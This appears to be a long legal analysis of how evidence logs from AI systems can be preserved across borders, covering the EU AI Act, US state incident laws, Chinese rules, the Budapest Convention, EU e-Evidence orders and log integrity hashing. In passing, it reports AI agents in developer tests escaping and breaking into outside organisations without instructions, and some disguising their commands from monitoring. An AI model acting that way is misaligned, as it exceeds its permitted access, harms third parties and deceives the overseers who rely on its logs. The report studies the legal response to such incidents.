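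Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request this documentation from model providers, along with any further information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act, and the providers must answer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This should discourage companies from ignoring a request, but Article 91 does not require a company to start logging or to suspend its deletion schedule.

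The Digital Omnibus added a power that comes much closer to a preservation order. Article 75a(6) allows the AI Office to make a company "retain all data and documents" that the office considers necessary for checking compliance. The power applies, with some exceptions, to AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The text sets no maximum retention period. Unlike a preservation order, the power may also cover data the company has not yet generated.

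This power would be difficult to use in the hospital case. The AI Office can only order a company to keep what the office needs to check compliance with the AI Act, and the Act places few duties on an ordinary coding agent. National regulators in the EU can ask the office to act, but it has up to four months to say whether it will, and logs with a 30-day limit would be deleted well before then. Under Article 75a(8), the office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not give the logs to a prosecutor for a hacking case. But the logs would still be on the company's servers, and a prosecutor who knew of the order could send a preservation request for them in the usual way.

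For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order urgent interim measures when a model risks causing serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. An order to keep logs might qualify, although the example in the text is keeping a model off the market. The Commission can also demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, which would help experts test a version the company has saved. It can require the company to switch off any logging of the Commission's tests to keep them confidential.

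The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says the AI Office had asked both companies for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

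*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. If the exclusion applies, the EU's rules are weakest during internal tests, when developers may switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do.

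### American states require reports, not logs

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. California allows 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

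These duties concern reporting and barely address what a company must keep. SB 53 lets developers redact sensitive passages in the safety documents they publish, but requires them to keep the full text for five years. None of the three laws appears to contain a general duty to store prompts, outputs, agent transcripts or saved versions of a model, so a developer could report an incident on time and still delete the logs.

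The Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights, or a catastrophe with more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over a billion dollars in damage. The break-in caused no such harm. The fourth requires no harm, but a model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must also have done so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

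Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably meets the condition about tests, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not their honesty. They were less sure about deception. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had merely used every available means to solve their tasks. METR later found that some agents had disguised their commands, so the case for deception is now stronger. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of a mass-casualty event. But the condition could also be read as met, since agents that escape a test and attack another company without instructions are a fairly good sign that something worse could happen.

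California's SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force at the time. If it applied, OpenAI would have had to submit little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until they have the information that a report should provide. They recommend broader reporting duties that include unreleased models, and powers for authorities to investigate further. They would have officials ask what prompts and incentives the agents had, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A company can answer these questions reliably only if it has kept its logs, so their proposal also needs a record-keeping duty.

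A reporting law can still help preservation because the authorities learn from the report that there is something to preserve. Suppose the Californian AI company had discovered the hospital break-in on 15 March and the incident was reportable. With 15 days to report, it could have waited until 30 March, the last full day before it deleted the first log entry. With 72 hours, it would have had to report by 18 March, leaving the authorities 12 days. But California's reports go to an emergency management office. Unless that office quickly alerts the police, and the police alert Lisbon, the logs may expire anyway.

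### China requires six months of logs

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, which include companies offering online AI services, to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs record how a network operates and any security incidents. They would probably show when and from where an account connected, but not necessarily what the user typed.

A second rule, in force since 1 September 2025, requires Chinese AI services to add visible labels to certain kinds of generated text, images, audio and video. A user may ask for a version without the visible label. The provider must then explain the user's duty to label the content, and must keep logs that include information about the recipient for at least six months. If someone spreads an unlabelled fake video, police can use these logs to find out who asked for it.

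China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities to act against the user, for example by suspending the service, to keep the relevant records, and to report the matter to the authorities. The measures do not specify how long the records must be kept. They also do not require providers to store everything, and they forbid unlawfully keeping prompts and usage records that could identify a user. Like the EU's rules, they largely exclude models that a company has not offered to the public.

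Foreign investigators would find these logs hard to obtain. China is not a Party to the Budapest Convention, so investigators cannot make an Article 29 request. Its Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without the Chinese authorities' approval.

The table compares the duties. Where it shows that a foreign authority can request preservation, this applies only if the company or organisation is in a state that is a Party to the convention.

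| Law or code | Which records | For how long | Who must keep them | Can a foreign authority trigger or use the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Automatic event logs of high-risk systems | At least six months | Providers, for the logs they control | It cannot trigger the duty, but can request preservation of the logs |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) (same dates) | The same logs | At least six months | Deployers, for the logs they control | As above |
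| AI Act, Article 73(6) (since August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027) | The AI system in its original state | Until the provider has informed the authorities of the change | Providers of high-risk systems | No, only the competent authorities in the EU receive the information |
| AI Act, Article 75a(6) (since August 2026) | Whatever the AI Office needs to check compliance | As long as the order lasts | Mainly companies that offer systems built on their own models | Only the AI Office can trigger it, but others can request preservation of the same data |
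| AI Act, Article 91 (since August 2026) | No new records, only information the Commission requests | No set period | Providers of general-purpose models | No, only the Commission can use it |
| EU code of practice | Documentation of incidents and models | Five years for incidents, ten for models | Companies that signed | It cannot trigger the duty, but can request preservation of the documents |
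| California's SB 53 | Full text of safety documents published with redactions | Five years | Developers of the largest models | As above |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Apparently no operational logs | No set period for logs | Developers of the largest models | Reports may alert investigators, if the state shares them |
| China's rules | Network logs, and logs of unlabelled content | At least six months | Network operators and AI services | Only with the Chinese authorities' approval |

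The EU may also share confidential information with regulators in other countries if it has a confidentiality agreement with them, but that does not help if the company never made the log.

### Should companies keep everything?

The simplest remedy would be a law requiring every AI company to store all prompts and outputs for six months, though courts in the EU would probably strike it down. Under such a law, investigators would rarely be too late to preserve logs, even when victims took months to notice a crime.

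The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the data retention directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), partly because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to serious crime. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court held that national laws also may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. Germany's milder law made companies keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, and left out emails and the content of communications. The Court rejected that too, in *SpaceNet* (2022), because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about a person's private life.

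These cases concerned telecoms and internet companies, and the Court does not seem to have ruled on AI prompts. But the objection to storing prompts is probably stronger. In 2014 the Court counted in the directive's favour that it did not give access to the content of communications. Prompts are content, and people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs that someone could at most guess at from a list of phone calls.

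The Court has accepted narrower measures. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious threat to national security, and retention aimed at particular groups of people or places to fight serious crime. It also allowed authorities to order the quick preservation of data that companies already hold, and cited Article 16 of the Budapest Convention. In 2024 it accepted general retention of IP addresses to fight crime in general, as long as companies store them so that no one can use them to build a picture of a person's private life.

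Preservation on request therefore has a stronger legal basis in Europe than general retention, and it affects far fewer people. But it fails when nobody notices an incident in time, as happened at two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Relying on it alone also gives companies a reason to log less, since a company without logs has no requests to deal with and nothing embarrassing to hand over.

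A middle course is to require logs only where they are most likely to matter. Article 12 of the AI Act limits the duty to keep logs to high-risk uses. This works well for decisions about jobs or loans, where the system's purpose is known in advance. It works badly for misuse, because an intruder can choose a general-purpose agent that the duty doesn't cover. A lawmaker could instead base the duty on a model's capabilities, as Anthropic does voluntarily with its 30-day rule for its most capable models. This would record more intruders' activity but would also mean storing the prompts of many innocent customers.

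For customers, a compromise might be to keep account details, connection records and the times of an agent's actions for six months, but delete the prompts sooner. The Lisbon prosecutor could then have learned which account was active at 02:14, though not what its user had asked for. The Court's 2024 ruling partly supports this idea. But usage records reveal more than an internet address does, so it is uncertain whether the Court would allow them to be kept.

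The case for mandatory logging is strongest for internal tests of agents that can hack. These tests usually involve no customers, so the privacy objection mostly doesn't apply. The volume of data is also manageable, judging by the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave the outside researchers. The logs may contain trade secrets and working attack methods that thieves would want, but a company that runs these tests already has to protect the models themselves.

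The Hugging Face case also suggests what such a duty should include. The computer that runs the agent should keep a separate record of every command and its exact time, because OpenAI's transcripts contained gaps and disguised commands. The company should store this record where the agents cannot reach it, and should keep a copy of each model version it tests. A retention period of six months would probably be long enough for most incidents to come to light. For the break-in of July 2026, it would have protected the logs until January 2027, well after the 15 states wrote to OpenAI and Alabama issued its subpoena.

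No current law clearly requires developers to log their internal tests. Such a requirement would protect the most evidence if the United States adopted it, because many of the leading developers are American.

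## Can a request reach logs spread over several companies and countries?

A duty to keep logs does little to help investigators if they cannot reach the company that has them. In the hospital case so far, one Californian company held all the agent's records. But many AI products combine the work of several companies, each of which may have only part of the record.

Suppose the intruder rented the agent from a software firm in Brazil, which had built it on the Californian company's model. The Californian company stores its logs on servers rented from a cloud company in Germany. The agent ran its commands in a temporary workspace provided by a Canadian company. The Brazilian firm knows the intruder's account name and what the intruder typed. The Californian company's logs show what the Brazilian firm's software sent to the model and what the model replied. Only the Canadian company can show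 which commands actually ran.

All four countries are Parties to the Budapest Convention, so Portugal can ask each of them to preserve data. But the prosecutor starts with only a session number that points to California.

### Which country should receive the request?

Under Article 29, one country can ask another to preserve data on a computer system "located within the territory of that other Party". Article 16, which governs domestic orders, covers data that a person possesses or controls, even if the data is elsewhere, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The United States could therefore order the Californian company to preserve the logs on its German servers. It is less clear that Article 29 obliges the United States to do this at Portugal's request, because the logs are in Germany.

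On a strict reading, Portugal would have to send its request to Germany, and the German authorities would turn to the cloud company. That company has the disks, but it probably cannot read its customer's encrypted files or tell which of them belong to the session, while an engineer in California could find the right entries in minutes. The cloud company might have to copy everything, including prompts from thousands of people unconnected to the case, and an order to do that would hardly concern "specified" data.

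Good reasons support a more generous reading of Article 29. Since Portugal may name the company without knowing where its servers are, it would be odd if the United States could decline because the company rents servers abroad. The article's grounds for refusal do not include the location of the data, and nothing in the convention stops a Party from helping more than it must.

The requested state's own law may still limit which logs it can preserve. Article 19 lets investigators extend a search from one computer to a connected one, but only within their own territory. A state that relies on searches because it has no preservation orders might therefore be unable to secure logs on a foreign server.

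American law is clearer on this point. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018 in response to Microsoft's fight against a US warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, according to *International cooperation on electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, a briefing for the Irish parliament (McLaughlin, 2026). The act requires communication and remote computing providers under US jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data that they control, whether or not the data is in the United States. A request under section 2703(f) can therefore cover the German servers if the Californian company counts as such a provider.

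The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which another country's authorities can send orders directly to American companies. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. Portugal has none of its own, and in 2025 Ireland's justice minister described an agreement with the EU as still to come. McLaughlin adds that Eurojust still saw problems with enforcement and with companies subject to conflicting laws.

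The Lisbon prosecutor's safest course is to send the request to the United States and name the company. A second request to Germany would be worthwhile if anyone learns that the servers are there, but the logs may not stay there because a cloud company can move files to another country overnight. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* warns that evidence may be in "multiple, shifting or unknown jurisdictions".

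### When one company has the data and another has the key

Possession and control can also belong to different companies. With a service like OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the Californian company might store encrypted prompts to which only the Brazilian firm has the key. If the Brazilian firm deleted the key, any copy the Californian company had saved would be unreadable.

The request to Brazil should therefore cover the key as well as the firm's own logs. A key is computer data, so Article 16 applies to it. When authorities search a system, Article 19 also lets them order anyone who knows how it protects its data to provide the necessary information, as far as is reasonable.

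If the Brazilian firm is innocent and wants to help, Portugal may not need to go through the Brazilian government. Article 32 allows a Party to receive data stored in another Party without that state's permission if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data voluntarily agrees. The firm could send its logs to Lisbon for the prosecutor to read the same day. However, Brazilian privacy law might limit what the firm may disclose, and Article 32 does not cover non-public data in a country outside the convention.

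### Can investigators follow the chain?

When the intruder used a VPN, Article 17 allowed early disclosure of enough traffic data to lead investigators from California to Japan. The drafters had in mind cases where several service providers each hold "one part of the puzzle". An AI agent's records are similarly split among companies, but traffic data reveals only some of those companies.

The Canadian company is the easiest to find. The agent's commands travelled from California to Canada as messages between computers, so a record of their destination and time looks like traffic data. If the Californian company counts as a service provider, Article 17 would require it to disclose that record quickly. The Brazilian firm's name is subscriber information, which Article 17 does not cover, although the internet address from which the firm's software contacted the model might help identify the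 firm. The German cloud company may not appear in the traffic data, because it stored the logs and did not carry the messages, and its name might be only in a contract.

A country could extend the method in its own law by requiring a company to name everyone else who holds part of the record. Naming cloud companies and tool providers would intrude on almost nobody's privacy, since their names reveal nothing about a user. A customer's name is more sensitive, particularly if the customer is an individual.

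The drafters suggested that each provider notify the next one. National law could then require the next provider to save its data, or merely permit it to keep data it would otherwise have to delete. This works well for telecoms companies, which are usually bystanders, but it is riskier for AI products because the next company in the chain may be the suspect. If the Brazilian firm knowingly rented out agents for hacking, it would learn from a notice from California that investigators were coming.

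A notice under American law also has no force in Brazil or Canada, so Portugal has to send each country a new request, which takes time. The companies' deletion schedules differ too. If the Canadian company keeps its command logs for only seven days, the relevant ones were deleted on 8 March, a week before the hospital noticed the break-in. The prosecutor might then have the model's instruction to copy the patient records, but no proof that the command ran.

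Even if every company preserves its part of the logs, investigators still have to match the entries. The three companies probably use different account names and session numbers, and their clocks may differ by a few seconds. Each request should therefore cover the identifiers that link one company's entries to another's, such as the number that the Californian company's server attached to each command it sent to Canada.

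### What the Second Additional Protocol would add

The Second Additional Protocol to the convention would make it easier to identify the companies in such a chain. Suppose the Californian logs give only a web address for the workspace where the commands ran. Article 6 would let the Portuguese authorities ask the company that registered the address who owns it, even if that company is in another country. Jafarov (2021) explains in *Draft Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* that they could seek subscriber information directly from the provider under Article 7 or have the other government enforce an order under Article 8. Article 12 provides for joint investigation teams, which would suit a case with evidence in five countries.

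The protocol's emergency procedure requires a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. The theft of patient records might not qualify, but an agent switching off equipment in intensive care would.

These tools are for disclosure, and the protocol gives investigators no new power to order a foreign company to preserve its logs. They would still need Article 29 or the company's voluntary cooperation. Jafarov reports that the EU's data protection authorities wanted a court or another independent body in the company's country to be involved in direct disclosure, except in urgent cases. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *The First Global Treaty against Cybercrime* makes what seems a fair point, that if enough states insist on being notified or consulted, direct requests to companies may turn back into dealings between governments.

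The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force and is not yet in force. Hungary ratified it in February 2026, and Costa Rica became the fourth state to do so in April, according to the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026). The United States signed it on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it, so a fifth ratification by another state would not give the Lisbon prosecutor these powers over Californian companies.

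### EU orders that go straight to the company

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's Regulation 2023/1543 on electronic evidence has let authorities in one EU state send a European Preservation Order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another state, without first asking a court there to approve it. The regulation applies wherever the company stores the data, and a company from outside the EU must appoint a representative if it offers a covered service in the EU.

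The company must save the data without undue delay and keep it for 60 days, which the authorities can extend by 30 (Morgan and Guard, 2026, *Ireland's new law to implement the EU e-Evidence Package comes into force*). A European Production Order then requires the company to hand over the data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Fines can reach 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

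If the regulation covers the Californian company, the prosecutor could send a preservation order to its Dublin office on 25 March 2027. The company would then have to keep the logs until 24 May, or until 23 June with the extension. With a production order, the prosecutor might have the logs in April, whereas mutual legal assistance requests to Ireland for electronic evidence take ten months on average.

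But it is uncertain whether the regulation covers AI companies. Matheson's *Ireland at the centre of e-Evidence Package* (2026) lists three groups of providers: telecoms and other communications companies, domain name services, and online services whose core activity is messaging or storing users' data. The German cloud company almost certainly belongs to the last group, but a model developer's core activity is arguably generating answers. A chatbot that keeps conversations until the user deletes them has a better chance of counting as storage than an API that deletes its logs after 30 days, and a service with zero data retention has the weakest case. Training logs are probably outside the regulation even if the developer is covered, because they are not data from a service offered to users.

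American law may also prevent the company from complying fully, because it generally forbids providers to give the content of communications to a foreign government without American legal process or a CLOUD Act agreement. The regulation has a review procedure for such conflicts. These conflicts mostly affect production orders, since saving a copy in California does not disclose anything to Portugal. Authorities in the country where the company has its EU base can also object to an order, for instance if it would manifestly breach fundamental rights.

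Suspects can ask for an order as part of their defence, as far as national law allows. Article 29 has no equivalent. If a thief had used someone's account to attack the hospital, the account's owner could ask the authorities to have the connection records saved before the company deleted them.

The EU expects heavy use of the new orders. Morgan and Guard cite an estimate that companies in Ireland will receive more than 300,000 a year, or over 800 a day. It is too early to know how well the system handles the volume. Many EU states had not yet passed the accompanying laws when it started. McLaughlin also reports concerns about funding and staff for the new Irish enforcement office, which expects to have 150 employees by 2028.

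### A UN treaty with wider membership

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could extend preservation rules to countries that have not joined the Budapest Convention. Its rules closely follow the older treaty's, including the 60-day minimum preservation period for foreign requests and contact points available day and night.

The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The United States has not signed, so even if the treaty took effect tomorrow, Portugal could not use it to have an American company's logs preserved.

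It also covers fewer investigations. States must share electronic evidence only for the crimes the convention defines and for other serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, according to the treaty text in a comparison by the Cross-Border Data Forum. Illegal access to the hospital's server would qualify, but the unlicensed release of an AI model would not if the maximum sentence were two years. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) defends the limit as a way to keep requests proportionate and avoid overloading national authorities, and says it reflects different levels of trust between states.

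That last reason matters for AI logs because people tell chatbots things that a repressive government would like to know. Such a government might accuse a journalist of fraud and ask another state to preserve the journalist's chatbot conversations. The UN convention does not permit its use to suppress human rights, and the Commission describes the convention's grounds for refusing cooperation in such cases as unprecedented. These safeguards work only if the official who receives the request recognises that the accusation is a pretext.

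States have not yet settled how the UN Cybercrime Convention will operate. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that in January 2026 states failed to agree on rules for meetings of the convention's future members, mainly because they disagreed about the role of outside groups.

The table compares the instruments.

| Instrument | Who asks | Who must act | For how long | Which data |
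|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 29 | A Party | The requested Party, usually by ordering the custodian to save the data | At least 60 days, then until a decision on the formal request | Specified stored data of any kind |
| Second Additional Protocol (not in force) | A Party to the protocol | A service provider, a domain name registrar or the other government, depending on the tool | No preservation period | Mainly subscriber information, traffic data and domain records, with other stored data available in emergencies |
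| European Preservation Order | An authority in an EU state | The provider's office or representative in another EU state | 60 days, plus 30 | Data held by the providers that the regulation covers |
| European Production Order | An authority in an EU state | The same office or representative | Disclosure within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | The same data |
| CLOUD Act with section 2703(f) | US authorities, including on behalf of another state | Communication and remote computing providers under US jurisdiction | 90 days, plus 90 | Data that the provider controls in any country |
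| UN convention (not in force) | A state that has ratified it | The requested state | At least 60 days | Stored data relevant to the convention's own offences or other serious crimes |

### Ireland

Ireland signed the Budapest Convention in February 2002 but had still not ratified it when McLaughlin wrote in May 2026. All 26 other EU states are Parties.

Ireland's absence from the convention matters because many technology companies run their European business from Dublin. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish companies that serve European users. A Japanese or Brazilian prosecutor who wants those companies' logs preserved cannot send Ireland a request under Article 29. Ireland also cannot join the Second Additional Protocol until it joins the convention.

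In 2017, Ireland wrote some of the convention's offences into its law, but not the investigative powers. A bill that includes them has existed in outline since February 2024 and was still only an outline in August 2026. In the meantime, Irish and foreign police have often relied on companies to hand over data voluntarily. The legal scholars McIntyre and Murphy, whom McLaughlin cites, object that this makes the process less transparent and often leaves people without safeguards against abuse.

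Prosecutors elsewhere in the EU can now get around the gap by sending their orders directly to Dublin, at least for the companies that the EU regulation covers. Prosecutors outside the EU can ask the United States for help if the American parent company controls the Irish records. The gap is widest when an AI company falls outside the regulation and only its Irish subsidiary controls the logs.

Companies in Dublin must obey preservation orders from Lisbon, but Irish authorities cannot yet send such orders abroad, because the law that would let them is part of the same unfinished bill.

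### China and Russia

China is outside the convention, so a foreign prosecutor who wants a Chinese developer's logs preserved would have to write to the company directly. China's Data Security Law bans giving data to foreign police, but the ban might not apply to preservation, since the company would only be saving a copy on its own servers.

Even so, a cautious company would probably refuse. China's 2018 law on assistance in criminal cases also forbids organisations and individuals in China to give foreign states evidence, or other assistance it covers, without the Chinese authorities' approval. The company could reasonably fear that saving logs at a foreign prosecutor's request counts as assistance. If the authorities never approved disclosure, the saved logs would be no use to the prosecutor.

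The location of the servers can help. If the Chinese developer serves its European customers from a data centre in Frankfurt, Portugal can ask Germany to order the data centre's operator to save what it has. The operator may again be unable to read the files because they are encrypted.

Russia never joined the Budapest Convention, even when it was a member of the Council of Europe. Its prosecutors have drafted a law that would set up a procedure for preserving data at the request of foreign authorities, but would bar Russian providers from carrying out preservation requests sent to them directly from abroad. The draft goes further than China's ban on handing over stored data, because it would expressly prevent a company from even saving a copy unless the request came through the state.

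The Russian Foreign Ministry warns that Ukraine and its allies could collect electronic evidence against Russia under the guise of unrelated criminal cases. A government that shares this fear will want to check every request, and the logs could easily be deleted before the checks are finished.

Russia started the process that led to the UN convention, and its government planned to submit the treaty to parliament by the end of 2026. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026), Russia intends to ratify with reservations, but their extent is still unknown. If China and Russia both ratified and the treaty entered into force, Portugal would at least have an official channel for its preservation requests, though it might still receive many refusals.

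### Models that anyone can run

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's help. The prompts then never reach the developer, who has training logs but no inference logs to preserve.

Suppose the hospital's intruder used such a model through a hosting company, which runs open models for paying customers. The hosting company is then the custodian, and Article 29 works as it would for any other AI company. But dozens of companies may offer the same model. The hospital's records may not show which one the intruder used, and the developer usually cannot tell either.

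If the intruder rented a bare server and installed the model there, the cloud company has the account details, payment records and connection times. The disk may also contain prompts if the intruder's software saved them. The cloud company could copy the disk during the rental, but it may wipe it once the intruder stops paying. The account may be in a false name, because the convention does not require service providers to check who their customers are or to refuse pseudonyms.

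An open-weight model is often easier to preserve than a commercial one, since investigators can download the published weights. This does not work if the intruder used a modified version, such as one with its safeguards removed. Investigators would then need a copy from whoever made or shared it. A website that distributes models may have records of who downloaded that version. These records would be nearly useless for a model with a million downloads, but a list of 40 downloads could include the intruder's.

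If an intruder runs the model on a home computer, only the intruder holds the inference logs. A preservation order would mainly prompt the intruder to delete them. The police would have to identify the intruder through other evidence, such as the VPN company's connection records, and seize the computer before the intruder wiped it.

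## What would preservation cost the company and its users?

A preservation order in the hospital case requires the Californian company to store records it would have deleted, some of which may contain trade secrets. If the intruder stole the account, the company also has to keep the innocent owner's private conversations because a prosecutor in another country asked for them.

### Trade secrets

A developer's logs can be valuable to a competitor. The settings of a training run show how the developer made its model, and an inventory of the training data shows what it bought or collected. Test results may describe weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed. Inference logs can also contain customers' secrets, since businesses put contracts and source code into their prompts.

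Preserving the logs doesn't reveal their contents, but it adds some risk of theft, because the saved copy may exist for months after the company would have deleted the original. The main danger comes at disclosure, when the logs go to foreign police and perhaps on to experts, defence lawyers and a public courtroom.

Under Article 28 of the convention, the state that supplies the data can require confidentiality if it could not otherwise comply with the request. It can also forbid the receiving state to use the data in any investigation or proceedings that the request does not mention. A receiving state that accepts either condition must honour it, and may have to explain how it used the data. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, that explanation need not list every time someone opened a file.

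Article 28 would probably not keep a developer's training logs secret if they became the main evidence against one of its managers. The Convention's drafters recognised that many legal systems require prosecutors to give the defence any evidence that points to innocence, and that anything heard in open court effectively becomes public.

Article 28 also applies only between states that have no other mutual assistance treaty, unless they agree to use Article 28 instead. The United States and the EU have had one since 2010, and it would govern what Portugal may do with the Californian logs, with a similar result. Portugal could use the logs for criminal cases and a few other purposes, such as preventing an immediate and serious threat to public security. The United States could add conditions if it would otherwise have to refuse the request.

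Article 15 gives companies weaker protection by requiring states to consider how their investigative powers affect third parties, as far as the public interest allows. The explanatory report lists "protection of proprietary interests" among the things to consider after the administration of justice, public safety and the interests of victims. A company could use this to argue for a narrower order, such as one covering a model's hacking tests but not the list of its training data. It probably could not block the order altogether.

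Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets, including source code, in the information they obtain under the Act. They may request only what they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it, so a prosecutor can't count on the AI Office still having its copy of a company's logs. Article 78 also does not affect any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law, so a company could not cite the article to resist a prosecutor's order.

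Courts can restrict who sees the evidence and how. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and their lawyers wanted to inspect its training data. OpenAI proposed that they search the data on its laptops in a single room in San Francisco, an arrangement the judge called a "very, very tightly controlled environment". In a motion for sanctions, the publishers complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say that OpenAI's engineers later erased the programs and search results the publishers had stored on one machine (News Plaintiffs, 2026). A criminal court could use a similar room for training logs, but investigators would then depend on the company's equipment, which is a problem if the company is the suspect.

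### Could a government refuse in order to protect its AI company?

A government could try to refuse a preservation request by citing its essential interests, but it would be hard to do so honestly, because saving a copy of logs in California doesn't give Portugal access to them.

The argument is much stronger at disclosure, because logs of a hacking test may contain attack methods that still work, and training logs might help a rival state build a similar model. The explanatory report says that states should not refuse to share whole categories of evidence, and that they should try attaching conditions before refusing a request on data protection grounds. By the same reasoning, before refusing, the United States should offer the logs with the attack methods removed, or on condition that only named experts read them.

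The International Court of Justice considered almost the same wording in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). France had refused to send Djibouti the file of a criminal investigation because intelligence documents appeared throughout it. The court held that France could decide for itself what harmed its essential interests, as long as it acted in good faith, and accepted the refusal. France had broken the treaty only by failing to give Djibouti its reasons. A government could probably withhold a developer's training logs if it gave a plausible security reason. Sparing the company embarrassment or a prosecution would not be a good-faith reason, but another state would struggle to prove that this was the real motive.

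The other state would also struggle to take the dispute to court, because under Article 45 a dispute about the convention goes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. Self-interest is probably the stronger restraint. The United States now sends more preservation requests than it receives, and a country that shields its own companies can expect other countries to shield theirs. A government could also protect a company less openly, by acting on the request a few days after the logs have expired.

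### Proving that the logs have not changed

A company that keeps its own evidence for two years may be suspected of editing it. To address this without showing anyone the logs, the company can run the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash, and deposit the hash with a court or another trusted body. Whoever later receives the file repeats the calculation and compares the results.

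Suppose the log shows that the agent entered the server at 02:14, the filter raised an alert at 02:15, and an employee closed the alert at 08:40. The company writes the times as 214, 215 and 840. In this toy version, it starts from zero and, for each entry, multiplies the previous result by 31, adds the entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9,973.

| Entry | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
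| 214 | 0 × 31 + 214 = 214 | 214 |
| 215 | 214 × 31 + 215 = 6,849 | 6,849 |
| 840 | 6,849 × 31 + 840 = 213,159 | 3,726 |

The company deposits the number 3,726 on 25 March. If the employee later changes 08:40 to 02:20 to look more diligent, an expert who repeats the calculation will get 3,106 and know that someone altered the file.

The toy version is easy to cheat, because the entries 214, 216 and 809 also give 3,726. Real hash functions make this practically impossible. SHA-256, which is widely used, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible results, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same one. Even a tiny change gives a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

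A hash proves only that the file has not changed since the day of the deposit. If the employee had deleted the alert and its closing time before the company calculated the hash, the one remaining entry would have given 214, and every later check would have passed. An early deposit is therefore more useful than a late one, and hashing the servers' logs every hour, before anyone knew of an incident, would be better still. A hash also cannot show that an entry is true, so the disguised commands that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts would have passed the check.

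Someone who has the hash of a short, predictable record can try to guess its contents by hashing each possibility and comparing the results. If the record is only a time of day, to the minute, there are 1,440 possibilities, which a computer can test almost instantly. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it and keeping the number secret until disclosure.

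The company can also hash each entry separately, then hash the list of hashes and deposit only that final hash. If a court later orders the company to disclose one entry, it hands over that entry and the list. Experts can then check that the entry belonged to the original log, while the other entries stay secret. This is useful when a log contains both evidence and trade secrets, because blacking out part of a file that was hashed as a whole changes its hash.

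### What storage costs

Storing a small amount of specified data costs almost nothing. The intruder's prompts, outputs and commands from nine days might fill one gigabyte. Ordinary cloud storage costs roughly two cents per gigabyte per month, so keeping that data for two years would cost about 50 cents.

Models are bigger. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes and costs $40 a month to store. A saved version that also includes what engineers need to resume training might be seven times as large and cost $280 a month. Keeping a hundred such versions would cost $28,000 a month. A large developer could easily afford that, but a university laboratory might not, so it matters whether the request covers one version or a whole training run.

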